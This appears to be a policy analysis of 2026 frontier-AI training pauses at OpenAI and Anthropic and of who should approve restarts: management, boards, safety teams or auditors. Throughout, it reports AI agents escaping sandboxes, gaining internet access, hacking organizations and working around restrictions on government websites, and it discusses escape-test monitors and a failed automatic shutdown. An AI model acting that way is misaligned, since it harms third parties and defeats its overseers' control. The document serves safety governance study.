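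OpenAI announced the halt on Friday, September 25. A few hours earlier, it had disclosed that it was reviewing several incidents from the summer in which its agents went beyond their instructions on federal government websites. Condon reported that those agents do not appear to have exposed any nonpublic information. OpenAI's incident report links the pause to the September 20 escape rather than to the website incidents.

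The halt covered training and evaluation of OpenAI's most capable models, as well as running them with tools. This time OpenAI published conditions for resuming while the work was still stopped. It would restart "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" and after it had validated its fixes and completed further adversarial testing. An outsider with access could check whether OpenAI had done the validation and testing, but OpenAI still decided how much testing was enough and how confident it needed to be.

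The model that had gained internet access would not resume training, and OpenAI planned a new run with more work on alignment. The pause became a cancellation for this model, which shows that a pause can end differently for different pieces of work.

For the adversarial testing, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI fixed, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The company also barred internet access during frontier training. On October 1 it resumed RL training and internal use of its most capable models. The halt lasted six days if it began with the announcement, or eleven if it began with the incident.

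OpenAI disclosed the restart 22 days later, on October 23. Until then, anyone who relied on its statements would have believed that its most advanced training might not have resumed. The October disclosure was fuller than the one in September because it described how the company had tested its defenses and acknowledged that the tests had found flaws. But there is no indication that anyone outside OpenAI assessed that work before the restart. METR and Redwood Research, which had found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems in an earlier pilot review, still had not verified the company's repairs by late October.

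Three days before the restart, OpenAI published its guidelines on safety documentation for frontier RL runs. Reuters did not mention any such documentation in its account of the restart. The guidelines were aspirational, so OpenAI broke no promise if it restarted without it.

### Whether the same run was involved in August and September

The public record does not establish whether the run OpenAI restarted on August 28 was the one that went wrong on September 20. If it was, OpenAI held back a run as too risky, cleared it, and abandoned it within a month.

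Some of the evidence is consistent with a link between the large run and the incident. The large run was presumably in progress on September 20, the incident took place in a training environment, and the halt that followed applied to OpenAI's most capable models. But OpenAI said the runs it held back in August were for future versions of Astra, whereas it called the model in the September incident an internal research model. A company of OpenAI's size has many runs going at once, including the smaller experimental ones it mentioned on September 1. TechSpot's article mentions the August hold on the large run but doesn't connect it to the incident.

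If the runs were different, the one restarted in August presumably stopped with the others in September and resumed on October 1. The incident would still have some bearing on the August decision, which OpenAI had justified by its new requirements for training environments. Either those requirements covered the research model and were not enough, or they did not cover it yet and OpenAI was training a capable model under weaker controls. The second explanation is plausible, because in mid-August OpenAI was still moving workloads to environments that met the requirements.

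### Anthropic's summer pause

On August 19, the day after OpenAI announced its first pause, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported Anthropic's view that its own guardrails prevented the kinds of misbehavior that might call for such a pause. About two weeks later, Anthropic disclosed that it had stopped some cybersecurity evaluations and its higher-risk RL environments. Its agents had escaped a test environment and hacked three organizations. A reader of the August 19 report would not have expected this disclosure, though the two statements may be compatible, for instance if Anthropic had already repaired the environments by then.

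How this pause ended is less clear than how either of OpenAI's did. Anthropic had restarted much of the work by early September. It is not clear what checks each environment had to pass before going back into use, who cleared it, or whether anyone outside the company reviewed it. The Responsible Scaling Officer presumably approved the restart.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who cofounded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, told Fortune (2026) that such temporary changes of pace were a good first step. But he wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" instead of ad hoc decisions to slow down, and he thought serious preventive controls still seemed to be missing. Anthropic's summer pause illustrates his concern, because outsiders trying to confirm that the company had fixed its flawed environments would not know what standard to check them against.

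In October Anthropic imposed a narrower restriction, suspending live internet access for all its internal evaluations. It reported on October 9, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies. In most cases Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal.

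That suspension lets testing continue, but the tests are somewhat less realistic, since a model that can reach only a simulated internet may not act as it would on the real one. Anthropic would eventually have to decide whether it had learned enough from tests without live access to restore that access. It is unclear whether it has made that decision.

### Anthropic's pretraining delay

Anthropic's most recent pause delayed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, "from November to January". Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the delay on November 30 in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. StanislavKrym (2026) reposted the passage about it on the forum LessWrong in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. No incident set off the pause. Amodei explained that Anthropic had recently decided to require a higher standard of alignment and security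 for its next generation of models than it then had, so it delayed pretraining, mainly to gain time to improve the security of the model's weights and the quality of its alignment.

The other pauses concerned work in which models act, by running code or using tools. In pretraining, a model mostly learns to predict data, so it is less likely to break into anything. The danger comes from the more capable weights the run produces, which somebody could steal and which the company will later have to train to behave. Amodei's two reasons for the delay fit this, and it makes sense to have security in place before the weights exist.

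Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic would postpone the training further if needed. The passage on the delay does not define what would make that necessary. It names two things to improve, but not the level either must reach or who will judge whether Anthropic has reached it. Six weeks is presumably an estimate of how long the improvements will take. Reaching January would not in itself show that they had worked.

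Anthropic's policy also sets no condition for resuming, since its firm rules cover only delays that depend on competitors. Amodei described this pause as a proactive step "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety", so Anthropic would set its own terms for ending it.

One commenter on StanislavKrym's post questioned whether the delay was real, asking if Anthropic might have finished pretraining one set of models and be using its computers for the later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. Outsiders cannot tell a deliberate delay from an ordinary gap between runs without seeing Anthropic's earlier schedule. Another commenter replied that faking such a public statement would be risky, because an employee would probably expose it. A third pointed to other sacrifices in the essay, including moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities work to alignment and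 safety.

These replies make it more likely that the delay is sincere. Amodei also argued that it was a significant sacrifice, since leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks would be nearly half of a three-month lead. But a developer can sincerely make that sacrifice and still resume too early, so none of this will help anyone judge the restart in January.

The announcement came 11 days after Anthropic's stock market debut, which followed an $81 billion offering, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026). Amodei wrote only that the company had decided "recently", so it is unclear whether it did so before or after the offering.

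This is still the best chance so far for outsiders to examine a restart before it happens. The public knows roughly when Anthropic plans to resume and has at least a month's notice, whereas OpenAI's September halt ended within a week of its announcement. Anthropic has also begun working with embedded evaluators, who are outside experts with access similar to an employee's (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). They could in principle examine the new security and alignment standards before January, but it is not known whether Anthropic will ask them to.

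Anthropic is also trying out a much shorter pause that would recur with each major model. After training a model that "advances the frontier", the company will wait 14 days before using it in research aimed at making later models more capable. The pause ends automatically, so the burden is on anyone who wants to keep the model out of use to find a reason within those two weeks.

### Delayed releases

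Both companies also held back finished models. OpenAI delayed Astra in August and decided by September 1 that its safeguards were sufficient for release. On September 28 it delayed a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its researchers raised security concerns, as Beaumont (2026) reported in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*. The new version was more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to balance that against the risk of unauthorized behavior. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

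The GPT-6.1 case is evidence in favor of self-certification. The company acted on an objection raised internally on the eve of its annual developer conference, when a new model would have been welcome. It is harder to tell what standard the company applied. Jain called the bar for safety and alignment "extremely high" but did not define it in the statement that Beaumont quoted.

Anthropic has paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures can keep up with development, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). Anthropic will presumably judge for itself whether those measures are keeping up.

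### The cases compared

The table covers the pauses in training and testing and leaves out the delayed releases.

| Pause | What set it off | What stopped | Exit conditions published before the restart | Who decided to restart | Outsiders' role in the restart | When the public learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July to August | The Hugging Face break-in; later, signs that Astra might be Critical | Frontier models running code or online tools in research; RL on models intended for deployment, for two weeks; the largest RL run, until August 28 | General aims, but no thresholds | OpenAI; no named person or body | None known | In part in early August; the two-week halt on August 18; the restart of the large run on September 1 |
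| OpenAI, September | A research model gained limited internet access on September 20 | Training and evaluation of the most capable models, and running them with tools | Validated fixes and more adversarial testing, with no thresholds | OpenAI; no named person or body | None known | The halt on September 25; the October 1 restart on October 23 |
| Anthropic, summer | Its agents hacked three organizations | Some cybersecurity evaluations and higher-risk RL environments | None known | Presumably the Responsible Scaling Officer | None known | Early September, after much of the work had restarted |
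| Anthropic, October | Unintended actions on real websites | Live internet access in internal evaluations | None known | Not known to have ended | Not known | October 9 |
| Anthropic, November to January | No incident; a decision to raise its standards | Pretraining of its next model | Better weight security and alignment, with no stated level | Still paused; presumably the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Not known | November 30, before the planned restart |

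Developers have paused even when no law required it and rivals were close behind. OpenAI wrote in August that its new security standards had come at "great cost" and delayed its frontier research. Every restart that a company has announced rested on that company's own judgment that it had done enough. But the table can include only pauses that became public. It would not show a run that a company stopped and restarted without telling anyone, or a case where a company had good reason to pause but carried on.

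### Judging a restart by what happened next

OpenAI's August restart may have been reasonable even though an incident followed in September, because every restart carries some risk and a risk worth taking sometimes turns out badly. A month without incidents after a restart is also poor evidence that the decision was sound, since careless decisions often have no bad consequences at first.

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose an observer initially thinks a restart is equally likely to be sound or premature, and the chance of a reported incident in the following month is 10% if it was sound and 30% if it was premature. A reported incident would raise the probability that the restart was premature from 50% to 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.10), or 75%. A month without one would lower it to 0.70 / (0.70 + 0.90), or about 44%. On these figures, an incident should change the observer's opinion much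 more than a quiet month, but there would still be a 25% chance that the restart was sound.

A lack of reported incidents is even weaker evidence of safety when incidents take months to surface. In June an OpenAI agent got around restrictions on an Australian government portal for Medicare statistics, but the authorities heard about it only in September, according to TechSpot. Anyone judging OpenAI's record in July would have missed it. An outside observer in August might have counted only a handful of incidents, but by late October OpenAI had notified more than 100 organizations of unauthorized activity by its agents as a result of reviewing its models' past activity, Reuters reported.

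The September incident also gives mixed evidence about the restart. The monitoring was faster than OpenAI's August rules required, which suggests that at least one of the safeguards behind the restart was working, but the automatic shutdown failed. That failure might have been bad luck if the shutdown had passed tests on realistic runs before August 28, but if nobody had tested it, the restart was premature whether or not anything later went wrong. OpenAI has not published enough about its August checks to show which happened.

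The October tests are a better clue than the incident. One of the flaws that OpenAI's agents found was in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool. Brotli's developers had corrected the root cause in their source code in February, before anyone knew it was a security problem, but had not released a new version. The flaw was therefore in the released software when OpenAI restarted its large run in August, and the company's earlier testing had apparently missed it. This shows that OpenAI's confidence in its defenses on August 28 rested on a less thorough search than the one it made a few weeks later. It does not show that OpenAI should have waited until October, because more testing will nearly always find something more.

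## The case for leaving the decision with the developer's management

One argument for letting management end a pause is that the people who built a system know best whether they have repaired it, and can restart work on each part as it becomes safe. The other is that a careful company may lose ground to careless rivals while it waits for permission, and that a company may be slower to begin a pause if it cannot decide when to end it.

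Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI presents self-certification as a permanent ideal. Anthropic favors third-party judgment of safety arguments in the long run and suggests that auditors or standards bodies might begin on a voluntary basis. OpenAI has described how it ended its pauses but has not argued much about who should end them. The people behind Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite gave the fullest defense of leaving such decisions to management, though they were thinking more about when to pause than when to resume.

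### What insiders know

Anyone judging whether OpenAI was ready to restart in August needed to know a great deal about its research clusters. OpenAI had isolated its research jobs, removed shared services that might be vulnerable, cut back standing access rights and set up slower, more expensive automated investigators to examine whatever its first detectors flagged. An outsider would have had to learn all this while the engineers were still changing it.

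Outsiders also have no settled standard to apply. OpenAI wrote in September that safety cases for AI would be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because of "the emergent complexity at each new level of AI capability". Whoever clears a reinforcement learning run has to rely much more on judgment than an aircraft inspector, who can check a repair against a manual. The people who work with the model every day may have the best judgment available.

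The events of 2026 give this argument only moderate support. OpenAI's own engineers were running the systems in July, when its models got into Hugging Face and, as Fortune reported, four other services. OpenAI then upgraded its defenses and restarted, but in September another model got out. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that the upgrades had proved insufficient. The September escape shows that people can know a system well and still be wrong about whether it is secure, though an outside reviewer might have missed the same weaknesses.

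Knowledge of the system is also a better reason to give the decision to engineers than to executives. If the decision belonged to whoever understood the repairs best, the OpenAI staff who made them would have a stronger claim to it than the chief executive. Insiders' knowledge does clearly justify having them gather the evidence, a task that even Alaga and Schuett would leave mostly to the developer.

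### Restarting piece by piece

OpenAI reviewed its halted research jobs one at a time and gave priority to safety and alignment work when moving jobs to the new, more secure environments. The order mattered because some of the halted work was needed to make the rest safe. If OpenAI had needed an outsider's consent for an all-or-nothing restart, alignment research would have waited along with everything else. A company can also use each small restart to test the new controls before relying on them for more work.

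A company in this position may have to make many small decisions in a week, and outsiders could not sensibly approve every one. But the largest training run required only one decision, and OpenAI held the run back for weeks after restoring much of its other work, so an outside reviewer would have had time to examine that decision.

A developer could hand over decisions about its riskiest work to an outside approver and keep the rest. OpenAI already sorts its work in a way that would make this possible, since it applies its strictest security rules to Astra and to cybersecurity work. An agreement with the approver could use similar categories.

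A manager who approves restarts one job at a time might also accept every job without noticing the total risk. If ten jobs each have an independent 1% chance of causing a serious incident, the chance of at least one incident is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or nearly 10%.

### Why Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause

The case for relying on developers' own pauses was different in 2023, when Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who had worked on the company's first scaling policy, argued that such policies were pauses done right. He reasoned that anyone who wants a pause presumably has some condition in mind for ending it, and should press companies to write that condition into their policies. A company would stop when its models reached a certain level of ability and resume only when it met set safety targets. Hubinger acknowledged that nobody yet knew what targets would be adequate for the most dangerous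 models, but he hoped that researchers would work this out in time and that governments would make the policies compulsory.

Under Hubinger's plan, companies would have certified themselves at first, but against conditions fixed in advance. On February 24, 2026, Anthropic dropped the central promise of its own version. That promise had never been absolute, because the old policy let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival was about to reach the same capabilities without equivalent protection. According to GovAI, Anthropic used to start from demanding safeguards that it could relax if competitors did not match them, but now starts from more modest ones and will adopt stronger ones only if competitors do or if it has a clear lead. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards, but security strong enough to stop state-backed hackers from stealing a model became a recommendation for the whole industry.

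Anthropic explained the change as a response to a collective action problem, since the danger to society depends on what all developers do. If one stopped to install safeguards while the others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic wrote that this had not happened yet but was likely enough to prepare for. In his critical essay *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, who said more bluntly that the company felt that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models".

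Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, had also helped METR develop the original idea of scaling policies. He wanted these policies to push companies to improve their safeguards and to give legislators tested practices to copy, and he maintained that a long voluntary pause had never been one of their main goals. He thought protecting a model from the most capable states might require stopping development for years, and he did not think Anthropic should do that alone.

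Karnofsky also doubted that a lone pause would alarm anyone, because a company may spend a long time unable to show that its models are safe or to convince others that they are dangerous. He gave the example of biological weapons, where Anthropic adopted stricter protections in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. Nine months later, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. A company that paused on the basis of such evidence might seem to be crying wolf. He added that the leading company is the most credible one to propose that everyone slow down, so a company that fell behind by pausing might lose influence over whether that happened.

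### Careful developers and careless rivals

Anthropic's argument applies to restarts as well as pauses. Each extra week that a careful company waits for approval gives others time to catch up or pull ahead. OpenAI's rule on marginal risk, which AiNews called "the competitive clause", makes a similar allowance for what rivals do.

But a pause makes the world less safe in this way only if the companies that gain from it are more reckless than the one that paused. Nick Moës, executive director of the AI policy nonprofit The Future Society, warned that OpenAI risked being "replaced by Anthropic" if it kept slowing down while its rivals did not, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach* (2026). That would be bad for OpenAI, but not obviously for anyone else. Managers are likely to think their own company is the careful one, so they are poorly placed to judge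 whether a competitor's gain would harm the public.

Moës concluded instead that any pause "has to be made industry-wide". If every developer restarts early because it expects the others to, they may all take risks that each would have preferred to avoid. Karnofsky doubts that developers are in this situation. He believes that some companies close to the frontier would see any rival's pause as an opportunity, so there may be no cooperation to undermine. At least some of their employees want cooperation, though they do not set their companies' schedules. More than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google signed a letter urging industry and government to pace frontier AI together, eWeek reported. GovAI accepts that the collective action problem is real, but concludes that Anthropic should therefore campaign harder for regulation than it has.

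The competitor argument is also in tension with the argument from insiders' knowledge. OpenAI's engineers may know their own sandboxes better than any outsider could, but they have no such advantage with Anthropic's, and a decision to restart because rivals are less safe requires comparing the two. Anthropic admits that in many cases it will lack the information to tell whether its commitments about competitors apply. An auditor or public agency with access to several companies would be better placed to make the comparison.

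How much a delay matters also depends on its length. Karnofsky was objecting to pauses that might last years, and a review that takes a week or two would reduce a developer's lead far less. Anthropic has since postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, with competitors close behind. Evidently it now believes that a temporary pause can help, though it may have believed this all along.

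### Trust after a withdrawn promise

Mowshowitz agreed that Anthropic was right to be open about what it would no longer do, and thought it much better to announce the change in February than to break the promise quietly later. But he objected that people had relied on the promise. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, recalled Anthropic employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company to the mast, as Ulysses was bound to keep him from steering toward the Sirens. He said this helped them justify working there. Mowshowitz concluded that "from this point, there are no commitments, only statements of intent." Outsiders would have to decide whether to trust the judgment of Anthropic's leaders, because they could no longer hold them to a rule.

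If management can withdraw a commitment to stop when it becomes expensive, it can also withdraw a commitment to stay stopped, and the pressure to do so grows with every day of the pause. Chris Painter of METR, whom Mowshowitz also quotes, feared that under the rewrite, which lacked fixed thresholds, danger might increase gradually with no single moment that set off an alarm. Danger could increase in the same way during a restart made up of many small steps.

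Defenders of the rewrite reply that the old rules were damaging safety work. GovAI explains that reaching a higher capability threshold would have forced Anthropic to adopt very expensive safeguards or even pause, which gave it an incentive not to declare that it had reached one. Karnofsky described feeling enormous pressure to conclude that models lacked the relevant abilities or that safeguards were on track, though he did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable calls. He also worried that the rules had drawn effort toward a few measures against the theft of model weights and away from dull but useful security improvements across the company.

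Karnofsky did credit the old policy with some successes, including getting many teams to cooperate in making models harder to trick into helping with weapons, which he doubted they would have managed otherwise. He concluded from this that targets work best when they are ambitious but achievable. Drake Thomas, another Anthropic employee, also thought the new policy was an improvement, but he conceded to critics that the company's early language, and many employees' statements about it, including his own, had shown "pretty poor judgement" (Mowshowitz).

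The reply is persuasive about the old rules. Even Habryka called them unworkable, and GovAI preferred an honest retreat to the alternatives it saw, which were pausing and falling behind, or keeping the promise but escaping it by arguing that the added risk was small. But the reply also counts against self-certification. If a costly pause puts staff under pressure to find that a model is harmless, it will also put them under pressure to find that a paused model is fixed. Dropping the promise removed the pressure at the start of a pause, because nothing now obliges the company to stop, but not the pressure at the end, when the company is losing money every day.

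Mowshowitz promised in April that if Anthropic paused for an extended period at significant cost, he would say publicly that he had been wrong about the company. The pretraining delay is the first serious candidate for such a pause. If Anthropic reaches January without the security it wanted and waits longer, that would be better evidence of good faith than the original announcement.

### How outside approval could deter pauses

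Karnofsky's account of the old rules suggests another argument for letting management decide when to resume. If people hesitate to report a danger because the report would trigger an expensive pause, executives may also hesitate to begin a pause they cannot end without outside approval. The company might then continue despite a danger that would otherwise have made it stop.

An example with invented figures shows how this could happen. Suppose a pause is worth $1 billion to a company because it lowers the chance of a disaster that would bring lawsuits, lost customers and new restrictions. Stopping the work costs $50 million a day. If repairs take 14 days and management can restart as soon as they are finished, the pause costs $700 million. The company gains a net $300 million, so it pauses.

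If an outside review begins when the repairs are finished and takes 30 days, the pause lasts 44 days and costs $2.2 billion. That is $1.2 billion more than the pause is worth to the company, so the company keeps working. The requirement meant to prevent a premature restart has then prevented the pause. The company will pause only if the whole stop lasts less than 20 days, which leaves less than six days for a review after the 14 days of repairs.

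The result depends heavily on assuming that the review starts only after the repairs and that all work stays stopped until the review ends. Changing either assumption can reverse the decision. The table adds three variations, also with invented figures.

| Arrangement | Cost of the pause | Gain or loss to the company | Does it pause? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Management restarts after 14 days of repairs | $0.70 billion | Gains $0.30 billion | Yes |
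| A 30-day review follows, with everything stopped | $2.20 billion | Loses $1.20 billion | No |
| A 30-day review follows, but most work resumes and the daily cost falls to $5 million | $0.85 billion | Gains $0.15 billion | Yes |
| A standing reviewer follows the repairs and needs 4 more days | $0.90 billion | Gains $0.10 billion | Yes |
| The same reviewer, with a 10% chance of taking 60 days instead of 4 | $1.18 billion on average | Loses $0.18 billion on average | No |

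Partial restarts are realistic, since OpenAI continued smaller training runs while its largest stayed on hold. A standing reviewer would already have access to the company's systems and would examine the repairs as engineers made them. Anthropic's embedded evaluators might do this, although they have no power to block anything. Whether reviewers could work this quickly depends on how long real reviews take, but outside approval doesn't require them to wait until the repairs are finished before they start.

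The concern in the last row of the table is harder to address. A company may worry less about how long a review usually takes than about a reviewer withholding approval for months. A deadline would limit that risk, but its effect depends on what happens if it passes without a decision. If the developer could then resume, it could submit its evidence late and wait for the deadline. Otherwise, the company would still face an open-ended pause. A workable compromise might be to start the deadline period only when the developer has delivered complete evidence, and to keep a second reviewer on call.

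The calculation also counts every extra day as a loss, even when the reviewer is right to refuse. For the public, those days are the purpose of the review, and the public may have much more at stake than the $1 billion the company counts. Independent approval might also make a pause more valuable to the company by giving customers and regulators more confidence in the restart. In the 30-day example, though, that confidence would have to more than double the pause's value to the company.

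Real figures would help, but OpenAI gave none for the cost of its new security standards. The history at best suggests that companies pause more readily when they control the decision to resume. According to Mowshowitz, a prediction market on whether Anthropic's old commitments would ever force it to pause stood at about 0% by April 2026. After withdrawing its promise, Anthropic halted or delayed some of its work three times in the same year. But OpenAI also paused twice in those months, under published rules that had not changed since April 2025. More capable models and a run of alarming incidents probably explain both companies' behavior better than any change in Anthropic's policy. No developer is known to have faced the choice in the example, between pausing with an outsider in control of the restart and not pausing at all.

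Requiring outside approval might also deter companies from describing a stop as a pause. OpenAI wrote in August that it had "temporarily slowed the pace of scaling", and it called only part of what it described a pause. If outside approval applied only to pauses, a company could avoid it by announcing a slowdown or a period of maintenance. An agreement would therefore have to specify which kinds of work, once stopped for safety reasons, needed approval to restart, whatever the company called the stop.

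## The case for giving the decision to an independent board or safety team

Speed and inside knowledge are reasons to keep the decision within the company, but not necessarily to give it to the chief executive. A board committee or safety team can also see the company's systems and meet at short notice, and its members may have less to gain from an early restart. Supporters of this arrangement would let such a body keep work stopped against management's wishes, though this would still be self-certification because the body is part of the company.

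A company could do this in at least four ways. It could require the consent of a board committee, or of trustees who own none of its shares. It could give its safety team a veto. Or it could have internal auditors, who answer to the board, check management's evidence before the board decides.

### On the day of the request

The monitor at Northfield, the invented company discussed earlier, caught 984 of 1,000 staged escape attempts. It met its 99% target only after staff threw out nine of the misses as faulty.

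If a board committee had to consent, the run would stay stopped until the committee voted on a request from the head of research. Its members might not know enough to tell whether the nine tests were faulty, but they could ask whether staff had looked as hard for faults in the 984 tests that the monitor passed. They could also insist on nine replacement tests, and the monitor would have to pass at least six of them to reach 99%.

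Trustees without shares could ask the same questions. They would have an advantage if the replacement tests went badly and the monitor needed another month of work, because they would not personally lose money from the delay. But trustees tend to be less involved in the work than directors, so they would depend more on whoever briefed them.

A safety team could act fastest. If its engineers wrote the escape tests, they might know by the afternoon whether the nine were broken. With a veto, the team could decline to sign. Its weakness is that it works for the executives whose run it would be delaying.

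OpenAI has been moving toward a version of this. Its September guidelines on safety cases also cover who reviews them, according to 卜 in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article on a Chinese financial news site. Before a frontier reinforcement learning run starts or continues, someone from another team writes a dissenting report that looks for flaws in the safety case and separately estimates the risk. The training team has to respond. Senior leaders, including the head of research or a vice president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run.

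OpenAI said it was already putting these recommendations into practice. It is unclear whether the vetoes were in force when the company restarted its most advanced training three days later, or whether the chief executive, who otherwise has the final say, could overrule a veto.

Giving every reviewer a veto prevents more premature restarts but also delays more sound ones. Suppose each of three reviewers independently has a 50% chance of objecting to a premature restart and a 10% chance of objecting to a sound one (both figures are invented). If one objection is enough to block a restart, the reviewers will stop 1 − 0.5³, or about 88%, of premature restarts and 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%, of sound ones. If it takes two objections, they will stop 50% of premature restarts and about 3% of sound ones.

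The extra delays are probably worth it when the danger is a model breaking into other companies' systems. But the calculation holds only if the reviewers judge independently. Three executives who read the same document and report to the same person may all object or all keep quiet, in which case three vetoes add little protection beyond one.

Internal auditors would advise the board without voting on whether to resume. Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, describes internal audit as a team that is independent of senior management, reports directly to the board and evaluates how well the company manages risk. He borrows a model popular in finance, in which the staff who build products have the main responsibility for managing risks, specialists support and challenge them, and auditors check the work of both. The head of audit tells the board how far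 to trust the chief risk officer's assessment of how large a risk is.

At Northfield, auditors would have told the board that staff changed the set of tests after seeing the results, and said whether any written rule allowed this. Schuett warns that staff may follow the company's framework only superficially, because a pause is so expensive. Auditors could find out whether this is happening by attending meetings, interviewing staff and reading documents.

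*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes audits of models, of the technical and organizational systems around them, and of governance. An audit of the surrounding systems would probably be the most useful before a restart, because it tests whether controls work in live conditions. Such an audit at OpenAI in August might have shown whether the automatic shutdown that failed in September was reliable.

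An annual audit would not help in a two-week pause. The company would need the rapid or continuous audits that Gomez and colleagues also consider, which keep findings current but disrupt work more. Outsourcing the audits would make them more independent but expose secrets to more people.

Schuett acknowledges that auditing adds friction, that senior management can capture the auditors, and that auditors can report only the weaknesses they recognize. Their findings also do little good if the board has no vote on whether to resume. Internal audit would therefore work better alongside a board committee's consent than in place of it.

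### What makes a body independent

Independence depends partly on who appoints the members, but probably more on who can remove them. A safety lead hired by the chief executive can still refuse a restart if the chief executive cannot fire or reassign her for it. The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) choose their own successors, which protects them from management. They are less protected from investors, because under the terms Anthropic set in 2023, a large enough majority of stockholders could change the arrangement.

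Independence also depends on what members own and what duties they owe. After OpenAI's board crisis, Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, pointed out that even directors elected by the LTBT owe duties to the company's stockholders. Anthropic would therefore get a more independent decision from the LTBT's trustees than from the directors they elect. The directors of OpenAI's company, by contrast, must now ignore shareholders' financial interests when they decide safety issues. A safety team is harder to insulate from financial interests, since AI companies usually pay employees partly in shares.

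Even directors with no stake in the outcome need accurate information. Schuett notes that non-executive directors work part-time and rely on executives, who may tell them what they want to hear. A committee that decides on restarts would need a few engineers of its own, with direct access to test results and monitoring logs, so that it doesn't rely only on evidence from the people requesting the restart.

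Companies must also decide what happens if the committee does not respond. If work restarts unless the committee objects, a busy or poorly informed committee approves everything by default. Requiring explicit consent gives management a reason to keep the committee well informed, because management needs its votes. Work could then stay stopped because two directors could not be reached, though a small quorum or a deputy on call would mostly solve this.

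The table shows how these tests apply to Anthropic's trustees and two OpenAI bodies: the nonprofit board's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) and the internal Safety Advisory Group (SAG).

| | SSC | LTBT | SAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the members | Presumably the nonprofit's board | The trustees | OpenAI's leadership |
| Members' financial stake | Not specified in OpenAI's framework | None | Probably shares, as employees |
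| Information | Can demand reports from management | Risk Reports and regular briefings | Reports on capabilities and safeguards |
| If members do not respond to a planned restart | Management may go ahead | Management may go ahead, unless a marginal risk argument plays a major role | Management may go ahead |

The trustees do best on the first two tests, but all three bodies do badly on the last. Their other strengths will not matter if management restarts the work before the bodies have formed an opinion.

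### OpenAI's board crisis of November 2023

People doubt that a board can hold out against management mainly because of the most famous clash between an AI company's board and its chief executive, although that clash was not about a restart. On November 17, 2023, the board of OpenAI's nonprofit dismissed Sam Altman, stating that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Directors reportedly felt that he had withheld important information and even lied to them, though Schuett advises treating these reports with caution.

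The board had the legal right to do this, but it gave almost no explanation, and over the weekend investors pressed for Altman's return. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, offered to hire him and any colleagues who wanted to follow. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned and Altman came back. The signers included Ilya Sutskever, a director who had voted to dismiss Altman. Within five days, OpenAI had agreed to reinstate Altman, and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving the board.

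A board's formal power was evidently not enough when nearly all the staff could leave for jobs at a partner company. A committee that refused a restart might face the same threat, and its members would remember what happened to the directors in 2023.

But refusing a restart is a much smaller step than dismissing a chief executive. Employees would keep their jobs and their leader, and most of the company's work could continue. If the company had published its exit conditions, the committee could also point to the test that the model or its safeguards had failed, whereas the 2023 board had little evidence to present. The 2023 dismissal also may not have been about safety. WilmerHale, the law firm that investigated for OpenAI, concluded that it resulted from a loss of trust and not from concerns about product safety or security.

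Schuett is unsure whether internal auditors would have changed anything in 2023. They might at least have given the directors an independent account of what management had told the board. That could have settled the dispute early or given the directors a case they could explain to staff.

### The committee since 2023

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee was weak at first. When the board formed it in May 2024, Altman was one of its four members, and it could only make recommendations to the full board (OpenAI, 2024). That September, Altman left and it became an independent oversight committee chaired by Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University. OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) gave it oversight of safety measures for both developing and deploying models.

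The committee now has the final say on whether OpenAI releases new models such as Astra, according to *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report. Extending that authority to resuming after a pause would be a modest formal change, since the same directors would vote on similar evidence earlier in a model's development.

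Paul Christiano, who joined the OpenAI nonprofit's board and its Safety and Security Committee on September 9, 2026, is unlikely to approve decisions out of politeness. He helped invent the method of training models on human feedback and was one of the first trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026), he put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three. He did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce this risk to an acceptable level. He listed slowing development "as necessary" among the steps a developer can take on its own.

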